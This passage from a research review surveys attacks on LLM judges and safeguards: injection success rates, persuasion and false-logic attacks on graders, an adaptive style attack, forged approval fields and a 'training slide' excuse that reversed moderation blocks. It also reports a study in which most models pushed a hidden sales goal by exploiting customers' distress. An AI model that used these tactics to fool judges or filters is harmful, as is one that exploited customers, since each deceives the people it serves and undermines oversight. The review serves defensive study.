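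The most recent large-scale figures come from model developers and mostly cover agents, AI systems that browse, write code or operate software for a user. In OpenAI's tests, as in NIST's definitions, a direct injection comes from the user and an indirect one from outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 0.21% on indirect ones for the newer model.

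These are averages per attack, but an attacker can try more than once. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on OpenAI's models and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. VentureBeat reports similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Model | Test | Success rate per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
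| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | – | 27.0% in 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | – | 8.5% in 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 attempts |

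A rate for repeated attempts can't be worked out reliably from the rate for one. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 17.8%, the predicted success rate would be about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt, so extra attempts on the resistant ones achieved little. To learn how well a judge resists persistent attackers, researchers have to run the repeated attempts and count the successes.

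A good result on one benchmark can also hide a decline on others. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's own document places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests, so it did worse than one of them. The June results don't describe Anthropic's strongest model, since it has now released Mythos 5.2 (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

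The agent figures are only a rough guide to how judges would perform. The attacks on agents are often stronger than a plain command, which suggests that a judge facing only plain commands would do better. But Gray Swan's attacks try to make an agent steal data, destroy files or move money, which a model has other reasons to refuse. An attack on a judge only has to make it a little too generous, and a high mark doesn't look dangerous. The Google models in the two judging experiments were Gemini 3 Pro and smaller Flash models, so those results don't establish how Google's later models behave as judges.

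Repeated attempts can matter in grading even though a student usually submits an essay only once. A student who knows or can guess which model the teacher uses can test different commands on it at home, perhaps 50 of them, and submit only the one that worked best. A static test with one attempt is therefore a fair guide only when the attacker can't practise on the judge or on a similar model.

### Why a plain command often fails

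There are three common explanations for the resistance of recent models, and they aren't mutually exclusive.

AI companies train models to rank instructions by source. Instructions from the company or the application's developer outrank those from the user, and commands in outside material have no authority of their own. OpenAI tests this ranking directly, and GPT-6 Astra had a 0.01% failure rate on direct attacks in those tests. That figure applies most closely to a grader with the rubric in the developer's instructions and the essay in the user's message. The ranking helps less when a teacher pastes the rubric and the essay into one message, because both come from the same source. The model then has to infer that the essay is material to assess and not part of the request.

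Another explanation is that developers train models on large numbers of injections. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to search for injections that work, and trains its models to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. The company credits this method for Astra's improvement. Successful indirect attacks fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra, which is consistent with that claim, but the two models differ in many other ways.

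Such training might teach a model to resist injections in general, or only the kinds it has seen. OpenAI addressed this for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker not used in the training, and Astra still refused at high rates. This is good evidence that the training generalises to new jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it generalises to commands in essays, where the model has to ignore an order and carry on grading.

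The last explanation does not depend on special training. An order to the grader does not belong in an essay on biology, so a model that interprets the task correctly may identify the order as out of place and disregard it. This would explain Claude Sonnet 5's resistance with a bare prompt, but training against injections would explain it equally well. Identifying commands as out of place would also help explain why some of them backfire in product recommendation.

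If commands fail because they look out of place, disguising them should help, but the evidence is mixed. Maloyan and Namiot surrounded a command with relevant-looking material and raised the success rate from 32% to 41% on GPT-4 and from 30% to 39% on Claude 3 Opus. On Llama 3.2 3B, the disguised version did worse. In the reviewer benchmark, removing the order to disregard earlier instructions raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 73% to 85%, which fits this explanation. But the most successful command in that test openly asked for a top score, and the long command in the Wharton study worked better than the short one although it was far more conspicuous. Looking out of place may make a command less effective only against judges that are already good at noticing such things.

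None of these experiments isolates one explanation in a grader. The developers' tests measure the combined effect of everything that went into a model. A test that did isolate one would start from one base model, train one copy to rank instructions and another on known injections, give a third neither kind of training, and have all three grade the same essays. Researchers could then move the same command from the essay into the teacher's instructions, where it would be legitimate, to check that the trained copies hadn't become worse at following instructions in general.

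## Testing whether an argument changes the verdict

Misleading arguments still change the verdicts of many models released in 2026. False claims and reasoning that only looks sound generally have more effect than flattery, claimed expertise or a confident tone. Measuring the effect of an argument is harder than measuring the effect of a command, because an argument should sometimes change a good judge's verdict.

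### When a changed verdict is a failure

In court, each side's right to a hearing means little unless that side could persuade the judge, but the better advocate shouldn't automatically win. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models as legal judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, so no answer could be treated as correct. They measured how much a model's decision depended on which advocate wrote the arguments. This shows how persuadable a model is, but not whether any particular decision was wrong.

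Researchers can count failures only when they know the right verdict in advance. Even then, counting only the bad arguments that succeed is misleading, because a judge could get a perfect score by ignoring every argument, including the good ones.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, dealt with this by testing good and bad challenges together. They asked seven models questions and kept those that a model answered the same way every time, whether rightly or wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed, in the same words whether the user was right or wrong. If $H$ is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts and $F$ is the share of incorrect ones, two quantities describe its behaviour:

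$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model distinguishes good challenges from bad ones. Bias, $c$, measures its tendency to keep its verdict whether the challenge is good or bad, and a negative value means it changes its verdict easily.

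Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good arguments and 60% of bad ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.03 and a $c$ of −0.77. After a stern warning, it accepts 50% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones. Its failure rate has dropped from 60% to 15%, but its $d'$ is 1.04, so it is no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. It just accepts fewer of both, which raises its $c$ to 0.52.

The seven models differed greatly. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, and their $d'$ was between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a $d'$ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in during 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. The models were defending their own answers rather than grading someone else's, but the same two measures would work for a grader.

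### Rhetoric added to wrong mathematics

Hwang and colleagues ran the first controlled test of persuasion on LLM graders. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from simple arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote flawed solutions, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers then added the seven kinds of appeal one at a time, using five templates for each kind, and 14 judges scored the results.

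The main results cover four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Qwen 2.5 models. Each case in the table is one judge's average score on one benchmark, so each appeal has 24 cases.

| Appeal | Cases in which the average score rose | Mean rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in return for effort (reciprocity) | 23 of 24 | 2.3% |
| The grader's past judgments (consistency) | 22 of 24 | 3.6% |
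| The grader's identity as a logical model | 20 of 24 | 2.3% |
| Expert authority | 18 of 24 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | 16 of 24 | 1.2% |
| Majority opinion | 11 of 24 | 1.4% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | 0.9% |

The appeals had less effect than these counts suggest. Any rise in an average counts as a success, so an appeal with no effect would succeed in about 12 of the 24 cases by chance. Appeals to majority opinion and pity succeeded in fewer cases than that. The mean rise also leaves out the cases in which the score fell. The largest rise was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19.

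The appeals lowered GPT-4o's average score in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark. Appeals to majority opinion lowered it on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, but appeals to reciprocity raised it on five.

Larger models were not reliably less susceptible to persuasion. Scores from Llama 3.1 70B rose in more cases than scores from the 8B version, and GPT-4o was more susceptible than GPT-4o mini. Combining two appeals had a greater effect than using one. When appeals to consistency and identity were combined, Qwen 2.5 14B's average score on one benchmark rose by 10.6%, from 3.02 to 3.34.

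The appeals also worked when the judge compared two solutions. A set of solutions that won 36% of its comparisons won 42% after the researchers added an appeal to consistency. The other set's share of wins barely changed, so most of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties.

Hwang and colleagues tested two remedies on Qwen 2.5 14B. Telling the model to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the effect worse, because the model included the appeal in its justification for the grade. Both tests used a single benchmark on which the appeals had raised the average grade by less than 2%, so they provide only weak evidence about either remedy.

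All 14 judges are now old models, and most of the effects were small. Even with no appeal added, the four main judges gave the wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. Some of those solutions deserved partial credit, but ordinary leniency may have distorted the grades more than the appeals did.

### Three kinds of persuasion

The appeals in that experiment say almost nothing about the mathematics. A student defending x = 14/3 as the solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 has three kinds of persuasion available:

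- **Tone and social cues** concern how confident the student sounds, how hard the student worked or who approves of the answer. The claim that a mathematician checked the working is an example.
- **False factual claims** would support a higher grade if they were true. The student could write that substituting 14/3 into the original equation gives 12, when it actually gives 8.
- **Flawed reasoning** can start from true facts and reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The student could point out that every step after the first is valid algebra and conclude that the answer must be right.

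The three kinds overlap. The mathematician's approval is also a factual claim, though about a person rather than the working. Fabricated research papers rely mainly on false facts, and persuasive product pages often mix all three.

### Invented progress and confident tone

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) offers the clearest comparison of tone with false facts because it tested both on the same material. Nine judge models assessed 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel. Each record contained screenshots and the agent's actions and written reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning, so the evidence of what the agent did stayed the same.

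In one record, the user wanted a check-in date of 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. The reasoning was rewritten to include the claims that the agent had selected 30 March and that the website had confirmed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, although the click on the wrong date was still in the record.

Invented progress of this kind made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V approve 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed tasks. A confident tone alone raised approvals by 5 to 10 points, and a careful, methodical tone had little effect. GPT-4o's false approval rate rose by 27.3 points, from about 29% to about 56%. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% expresses this sort of rise relative to the starting rate.

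Models that were better at interpreting the screenshots, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, were harder to mislead. But misreading the screenshots doesn't fully explain the failures, because claims of invented progress still raised GPT-4o's false approvals by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions.

A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the rise from 27 to 18 points on GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. But strong warnings also made judges reject more of the tasks that agents had really completed, with approval falling by 10 to 20 points under the strongest measures. The researchers concluded that the warnings mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at recognising invented progress. In Basta and colleagues' terms, the warnings changed $c$ more than $d'$.

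### False logic in a game with fixed rules

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees of *Call of Cthulhu*, a role-playing game in which players describe their actions in ordinary language. The rules require a dice roll to decide whether a risky action succeeds, and the study tested whether a player could talk the referee out of requiring the roll. Flawed reasoning had the largest effect. Three models wrote the 5,376 player statements in the benchmark, CoC-Seduce, and experienced human players and game masters checked them.

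Each scenario has four versions. A neutral version describes the action plainly. Of the others, one plays down the risk, another claims relevant expertise, and the third gives a plausible but irrelevant reason why the action should succeed, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. The researchers distinguish these statements from prompt injection because none of them contains a command to the referee.

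The table shows how often selected referees wrongly waived a required roll.

| Referee | Neutral | Risk played down | Claimed expertise | False logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.1% | 8.3% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 18.9% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
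| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 3.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% | 17.1% |

False logic raised Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate about tenfold, but the model was no more lenient towards players who claimed expertise. False logic also misled GPT-5.4 in 43% of cases, although that model had mostly resisted the injected command in the peer-review experiment. This contrast is only suggestive because the two tests involve very different tasks.

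False logic was the most effective style against 17 of the 22 models. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 did better than both. The two models classed as reasoning models in the study had no advantage. DeepSeek-R1 was the worst of the four DeepSeek models, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did worse than the standard one.

The errors were almost all in the player's favour. When an action was routine and needed no roll, the referees demanded one in only 0.08% of cases. This suggests they were not generally confused about the rules, though the routine cases may have been easier.

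The failure rates depend heavily on which model wrote the statements. Referees failed on 17.0% of the samples written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1% of those written by GPT-5.4. Some of that gap comes from the scenarios, since even Gemini's neutral versions caused errors in 6.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for GPT-5.4's. The comparison between styles is more reliable because each scenario appears in all four styles. But the false-logic versions can add details that the scenario doesn't establish, so some of their effect may come from false facts rather than bad reasoning.

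The players' statements were also fixed in advance, whereas real players can try again. In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen et al., 2026), nine experienced players tried a similar game with an LLM as the rules judge. Six said its checks were easy or fairly easy to get around, although six also thought its rejections were on the whole legitimate.

### Comparing the effects

The table below lists the main results. Effects are directly comparable only within a study, because tasks, models and measures differ between studies.

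| Kind of persuasion | What the researchers added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and social cues | Seven appeals (Hwang and colleagues) | Average score up by 0.9–3.6% where it rose |
| Tone and social cues | Confident tone (*Gaming the Judge*) | False approvals up by 5–10 points |
| Tone and social cues | Claimed expertise (Chen and colleagues) | Wrongly waived rolls up by 6 points |
| False factual claims | Invented progress (*Gaming the Judge*) | False approvals up by 20–30 points on two judges |
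| Flawed reasoning | False logic (Chen and colleagues) | Wrongly waived rolls up by 13 points |

In both studies that allow a direct comparison, tone and social cues had less effect on the verdict than false facts or flawed reasoning. Neither study shows which of the latter two is more effective, because neither tested them separately on the same cases.

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked older models factual questions. They continued only if the model answered correctly and then rejected a false claim stated without an argument, which excluded cases where the claim alone changed the model's answer. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the same claim.

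Llama 3.1 405B avoided the wrong answer in 88% of cases when the arguments used a slippery slope, but in only 29% when they used equivocation (switching between two senses of a word). The researchers conclude that distraction and distortion work better than faulty inference. Their categories don't match those behind the game results, which seem to contradict this conclusion. For example, an irrelevant reason why a wall is easy to climb could count as a distraction. The study also classifies appeals to authority inconsistently, as faulty inference in its definitions and as distraction in its results. Its arguments used invented facts as well as true ones, so the failures can't be attributed to logic alone.

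### Style attacks that add no claims

A judge's verdict can also change when the text's meaning stays the same. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built an attack called BITE that alters only the style of an answer, for example by making it longer or changing its tone. It is adaptive, and it learns each judge's preferences over 25 attempts. Before each attempt, it gives every available edit $b$ a value:

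$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_b + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}$$

Here $x$ is a numerical summary of the question and the current answer. The first term uses $\hat{\theta}_b$, which BITE has learned from earlier attempts, to estimate how much the edit would raise the score. The second term uses $A_b$, a record of earlier attempts, and is larger for edits that BITE has rarely tried on similar answers. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between repeating what has worked and trying something new. BITE applies the edit with the highest value, submits the answer to the judge and updates its estimates.

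BITE raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale and succeeded in more than 65% of cases, counting any increase as a success. It also worked on questions with factual answers, where style shouldn't matter. Its average gains on five judges ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for the best injected command on each judge. But BITE had 25 attempts, while each command had one. If a judge's scores varied a little between runs, keeping the best of 25 would produce some increase by luck even if the edits did nothing.

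Some of the gain may also be deserved. In a test on research papers, BITE raised DeepSeek-R1's average score from 5.67 to 7.63. Repeatedly rewriting the papers for fluency and clarity, as an honest author might, raised it to 6.84, about 60% of that increase. Randomly chosen style edits raised it to 7.31, so the learned strategy added only 0.32 points.

All the judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics. Other features affected the judges' scores differently, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, more special characters raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered them from o3-mini. Answers tuned to one judge often failed on another, so this attack works best when the attacker can tune answers on the target judge. Subtracting the estimated effect of simple features such as length and headings barely changed the inflated scores.

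### Why arguments get through where commands do not

An order to the grader looks out of place in a student's work, but a misleading claim about the mathematics can have the same form as a sound one, so the grader has to weigh what it says.

If this explanation is right, arguments should fail when the task doesn't call for weighing them. A second experiment by Basta and colleagues fits this prediction. The same seven models acted as customer-support agents, under a policy that let them change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity, so the user's arguments were irrelevant to the decision. Five of the models never made the change without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each. They included Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. Security training could also explain the result, since developers have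 good reason to teach models not to hand over accounts.

If the explanation is right, apparent evidence should also work better than pressure. In the question-answering experiment, some users cited a textbook in support of their answer without describing what was in it. Compared with plain disagreement, this made five of the seven models more likely to concede, and it made four of them worse at distinguishing right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, and it made the two GPT-6 models concede less often.

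Checking an argument is difficult partly because models tend to repair it as they read. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that omits a rule it needs. A formal checking program rejected the faulty step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. The judge's confidence doesn't reveal the problem. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained highly confident when assessing the logic of fallacious comments, and Claude was slightly more confident about those than about sound ones.

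Style attacks show that the explanation is incomplete, because they raise scores even on factual questions without giving the judge a new claim to weigh. Judges must also have learned preferences that affect the grade regardless of relevance. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar effect from labels describing a text's source, date or author. The labels changed verdicts moderately on factual explanations and much more on creative writing, and the judges often didn't mention them in their reasons. The difference may arise because a judge's preferences can affect the verdict more when no answer is clearly right.

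Models that are good at a task are not reliably good at noticing misleading advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, as agents on 24 tasks. The agents had to find a safe download, avoid a scam listing or choose the one proposed code change that fixed a security flaw. The code task is close to judging, since the agent had to pick one good proposal out of four. GPT-5, which had the right answer, gave the agents advice at every step.

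Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice reduced this by about 41 percentage points, and by about 26 points on the code tasks. Honest advice raised it by about 20 points. A model's success rate without advice was only weakly correlated with its success rate under malicious advice ($r = 0.28$, $p = 0.25$), but with only 18 combinations of model and task, the link could still be fairly strong.

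The agents could often recognise bad advice when asked about it directly. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), and the average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for honest advice. The models apparently had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't use it when choosing what to do. Similarly, a grader might know how to expand a bracket but still accept a student's argument for an incorrect expansion.

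The researchers then evaluated the adviser's recommendation separately from the argument for it. They used one query to extract the recommended action, another to rate that action without the adviser's words in the prompt, and a third to choose an action with no advice. A formula combined the answers and kept a running estimate of how helpful the adviser was. This method recovered about 36 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice, while a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered about 18. Both methods also made the agents ignore some good advice. When the adviser was honest, their success rate fell by about 17 points with the separate queries and 16 with the warning.

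## Measuring how much manipulation the judge misses

Recent LLM judges catch nearly every injected command when researchers ask them to look for one, but the same judges miss between a fifth and two-fifths of phishing emails. Two small commercial models did only a little better than guessing at telling exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk.

Low recall can have two causes. The judge may be unable to distinguish manipulative texts from innocent ones, or it may distinguish them well but have too high a threshold for flagging a text. The first problem is hard to fix, but a developer can correct the second by lowering the threshold.

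### Commands and phishing emails

In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave the same judges several detection tasks. For the command task, they took 100 tool results from InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on AI agents. Each result contained an attacker's instruction. They made a clean version of each by replacing the instruction with harmless filler. For the phishing task, they drew 100 phishing and 100 legitimate emails from a public collection of 18,650.

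They tested two GPT models, three open-weight GLM models and two systems that are not LLM judges in the usual sense. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Llama Guard 3 is a small classifier that Meta trained for safety filtering.

| Judge | Recall on injected commands | Recall on phishing emails |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 79% |
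| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 64% |
| Jev 1.13 | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30% | 52% |

Apart from Llama Guard 3, the judges flagged none of the clean tool results and at most one of the 100 legitimate emails.

GPT-6 Astra missed 5 commands and 36 phishing emails, a gap of 31 percentage points in recall. With 100 cases of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

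$$0.31 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{100}}$$

or roughly 21 to 41 points. The smallest gap among the LLM judges, 17 points for GLM-5.1, has an interval of about 9 to 25. Chance can't explain either. Llama Guard 3 did better on phishing than on commands, probably because its training covered harmful content and not instructions hidden in a tool's output.

Phishing emails are an imperfect stand-in for adversarial persuasion because they try to deceive the recipient rather than the judge. Li and colleagues came closer to attacking the judge when they added false evidence to the emails.

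### Forged approvals

On the moderation task, where the judges had to block harmful requests, simple commands and excuses, such as a claim to be a security researcher, reversed at most 6% of any judge's blocks, and an order to ignore the question reversed none.

In the phishing test, the researchers added fields that falsely marked the email as having passed moderation and spam checks. These forged approvals reversed 33% of GPT-6 Astra's flags and 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 11% of the GLM judges'. The two GPT judges changed 4% to 5% of their phishing verdicts when given the same email again, so ordinary inconsistency explains little of the effect. The GPT judges' reversal rates are rough because they cover only the 64 and 61 phishing emails that the two judges had caught.

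The 6% and 33% figures come from different attacks as well as different tasks. In two comparisons using more similar attacks, phishing flags were also reversed more often than moderation blocks. Excuses reversed at most 6% of moderation blocks, but an excuse adapted to email, which claimed the message was only a training example, reversed up to 28% of the LLM judges' phishing flags. A forged verdict from an earlier moderation service reversed none of Jev's moderation blocks but 24% of its phishing flags.

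Forged evidence about the text worked better than a bare claim of authority. On Jev, a forged field showing a clean spam check or no threat reversed 10% to 13% of phishing flags, while a claim that an administrator had approved the email, or a fake system message, reversed 3% to 5%. Similarly, in *Gaming the Judge*, invented progress worked better than a confident tone.

A judge may treat such a record as a reason not to examine the text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports this pattern in judges given documents along with a record of whether the documents were current. Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught fewer problems when they had the record. Warning them that it was incomplete restored most or all of the lost catches, but also brought false alarms back to about the level seen without the record. The warning apparently made the judges rely on the texts instead of the record, without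 making them better at weighing the two against each other.

Moderation verdicts were vulnerable to some attacks. One sentence, which asked only for a general explanation of why someone might attempt the harmful act, for use on a training slide, reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When Li and colleagues tested the two parts of the sentence separately, the request for an explanation was just as effective alone, while the training purpose reversed only 5% to 6% of blocks. Some of these reversals may have been correct, because explaining why people commit a crime can be harmless even when explaining how to commit it is not.

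The difference between the tasks was also smaller against an adaptive attacker. A search program added phrases from a pool of nine, kept those that lowered the judge's suspicion, and stopped after at most eight queries. It got 13 to 20 of 50 phishing emails and 11 to 14 of 50 harmful requests past GPT-6 Astra, depending on the feedback it received. With samples this small, the two tasks could be equally vulnerable to the search.

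### What the gap does not show

The two tasks use different texts, so the gap in recall does not prove that judges find persuasion harder to detect than commands. Each injected tool result differs from its clean version by a single instruction, so the judge only has to find that instruction. A judge that recognizes a phishing email does so by considering its sender, links, urgency and tone together. A test with well-disguised commands and crude phishing emails might produce the opposite gap. Li and colleagues note that their conclusion about tasks that need an overall judgment comes from one task and one collection of English emails.

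Some of the missed emails may not be phishing at all. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) notes that researchers often use collections of ordinary spam as phishing data. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) had to relabel one large collection because its positive label meant spam rather than phishing, and it found 12,477 conflicting labels in another. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a model to audit 18,634 phishing and legitimate emails. The model disputed 22% of the labels, but it also makes mistakes, so these are only suspected errors. The audited set is close in size to the one Li and colleagues sampled and may be a copy with a few emails removed, though this is unconfirmed.

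If 20 of the 100 emails labelled phishing were really ordinary spam, and GPT-6 Astra rightly passed them all, it would have caught 64 of the 80 real phishing emails, a recall of 80%. The opposite mistake, labelling a phishing email legitimate, was probably rarer in the sample. If it had been common, six fairly accurate judges should have flagged more than one of the emails labelled legitimate.

### Blindness or a badly set threshold

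Li and colleagues counted an answer as a flag when the judge put the probability of phishing at 0.5 or more. They did not tune this threshold, because they needed their only clean texts to measure false alarms. This avoids inflating the judges' results, but 0.5 may be a poor threshold for a judge that almost never raises a false alarm.

The sensitivity measure $d'$ gives a rough idea of what a lower threshold might do. Suppose GPT-6 Astra's true false-positive rate on emails is 1%, which is compatible with no false alarms in 100, and that its suspicion scores for phishing and legitimate emails follow normal curves of equal width. Then

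$$d' = z(0.64) - z(0.01) \approx 0.36 + 2.33 = 2.69$$

If a developer lowered the threshold until the judge flagged 5% of legitimate emails, recall would rise to about 85%. On these assumptions, the judge distinguishes phishing from legitimate email quite well, and its low recall comes mostly from a high threshold.

The estimate depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. If the judge gives most of the missed emails a probability close to zero, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch almost none of them. The LLM judges in this experiment stated their probabilities in their answers, and Li and colleagues consider stated probabilities weaker evidence of confidence than those a model computes internally.

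Their results for Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers that Meta built to detect injections, show that a detector can miss injections because its threshold is too high or because it can barely tell them from clean texts. At a threshold of 0.5, neither version would have flagged any injected commands, because both scored almost all of them far below that. The researchers therefore reset each threshold using the scores of clean texts. The larger version then caught 64% of commands with a false-positive rate of 5%, so it could distinguish many of them from clean texts despite its low scores. The smaller version caught 11% with a false-positive rate of 4%, which is little better than flagging texts at random.

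Jev's recall also varied greatly between studies. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested Jev 1.13 on 1,500 emails in November 2026. It caught 98% of the phishing emails, compared with 62% in the earlier study, but only 71% of its flags were correct. That works out to about 290 false alarms among 760 legitimate emails, or 38%. The three LLMs in the test behaved similarly, with recall of at least 92% and precision of 65% to 70%.

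By the same rough arithmetic, Jev's $d'$ was about 2.6 in the study by Li and colleagues and 2.3 in the one by Malik and colleagues, so most of the difference in recall could come from how readily Jev flagged emails. But the two studies used different emails, and Malik and colleagues gave the models only a summary of each one: the sender, the subject line, whether it had a link or an attachment, and a few scores such as the number of spelling errors. Their results therefore don't show that lowering Jev's threshold would bring it to 98% on the emails used by Li and colleagues.

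A study can separate the two causes by recording a score for every text and reporting recall at several false-positive rates. *CyberCane* (2026) sets its phishing thresholds using only legitimate mail, which it keeps separate from the test emails, so that each threshold matches a chosen budget of false alarms. It also reports a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates of up to 2%. The ordinary AUROC gives credit for good performance at thresholds that would flood a mailbox with alarms. If $A$ is the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of $f$, the usual normalised version is

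$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{A - f^2/2}{f - f^2/2}\right)$$

The result is 0.5 for a detector that guesses, which has an area of $f^2/2$, and 1 for a perfect detector, which has an area of $f$.

The same measures can show whether a change to the prompt improves the judge or only makes it flag more inputs. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) added six examples to the prompts of some older models checking web addresses. GPT-4o then missed 584 phishing addresses instead of 863, and its AUROC rose from 87.5% to 90.5%. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, the examples made the model better at distinguishing phishing addresses from legitimate ones.

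### Sales talk that exploits the customer

Advice from sales assistants gives clearer evidence that judges miss manipulation. In a study from November 2026, Jiang and colleagues collected and labelled 619,600 replies from 15 models playing companies' chat assistants, many with a sales goal the customer couldn't see.

The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. Before giving a model a goal, they asked it 20 times which option it recommended, and kept the decision only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed. They then told the model to steer customers towards the other option. In one case, an airline's assistant recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher every time, until the airline's instructions told it to promote the voucher. Because the goal always opposed the model's own advice, the researchers could attribute a shift towards the other option to the instructions.

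The customers' messages came in matched pairs that differed by one sentence. In one version the customer disclosed a difficulty (distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge or having nobody to ask), and in the other the customer stated the opposite. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to do it.

A push counted as exploitative if at least one sentence used the customer's situation as a reason to take the option, or as pressure to decide immediately or stop asking others. Arguing from the product's merits, expressing sympathy and explaining costs did not count. The detectors had to separate exploitative pushes from the rest. Each combination of decision, difficulty, model and message type had equal numbers of both, so a detector that read only the customer's message scored exactly 50%.

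| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three small open-weight judges, untrained | 52–53% | 54–55% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untrained | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, untrained | 62% | 67% |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | 64% | 70% |
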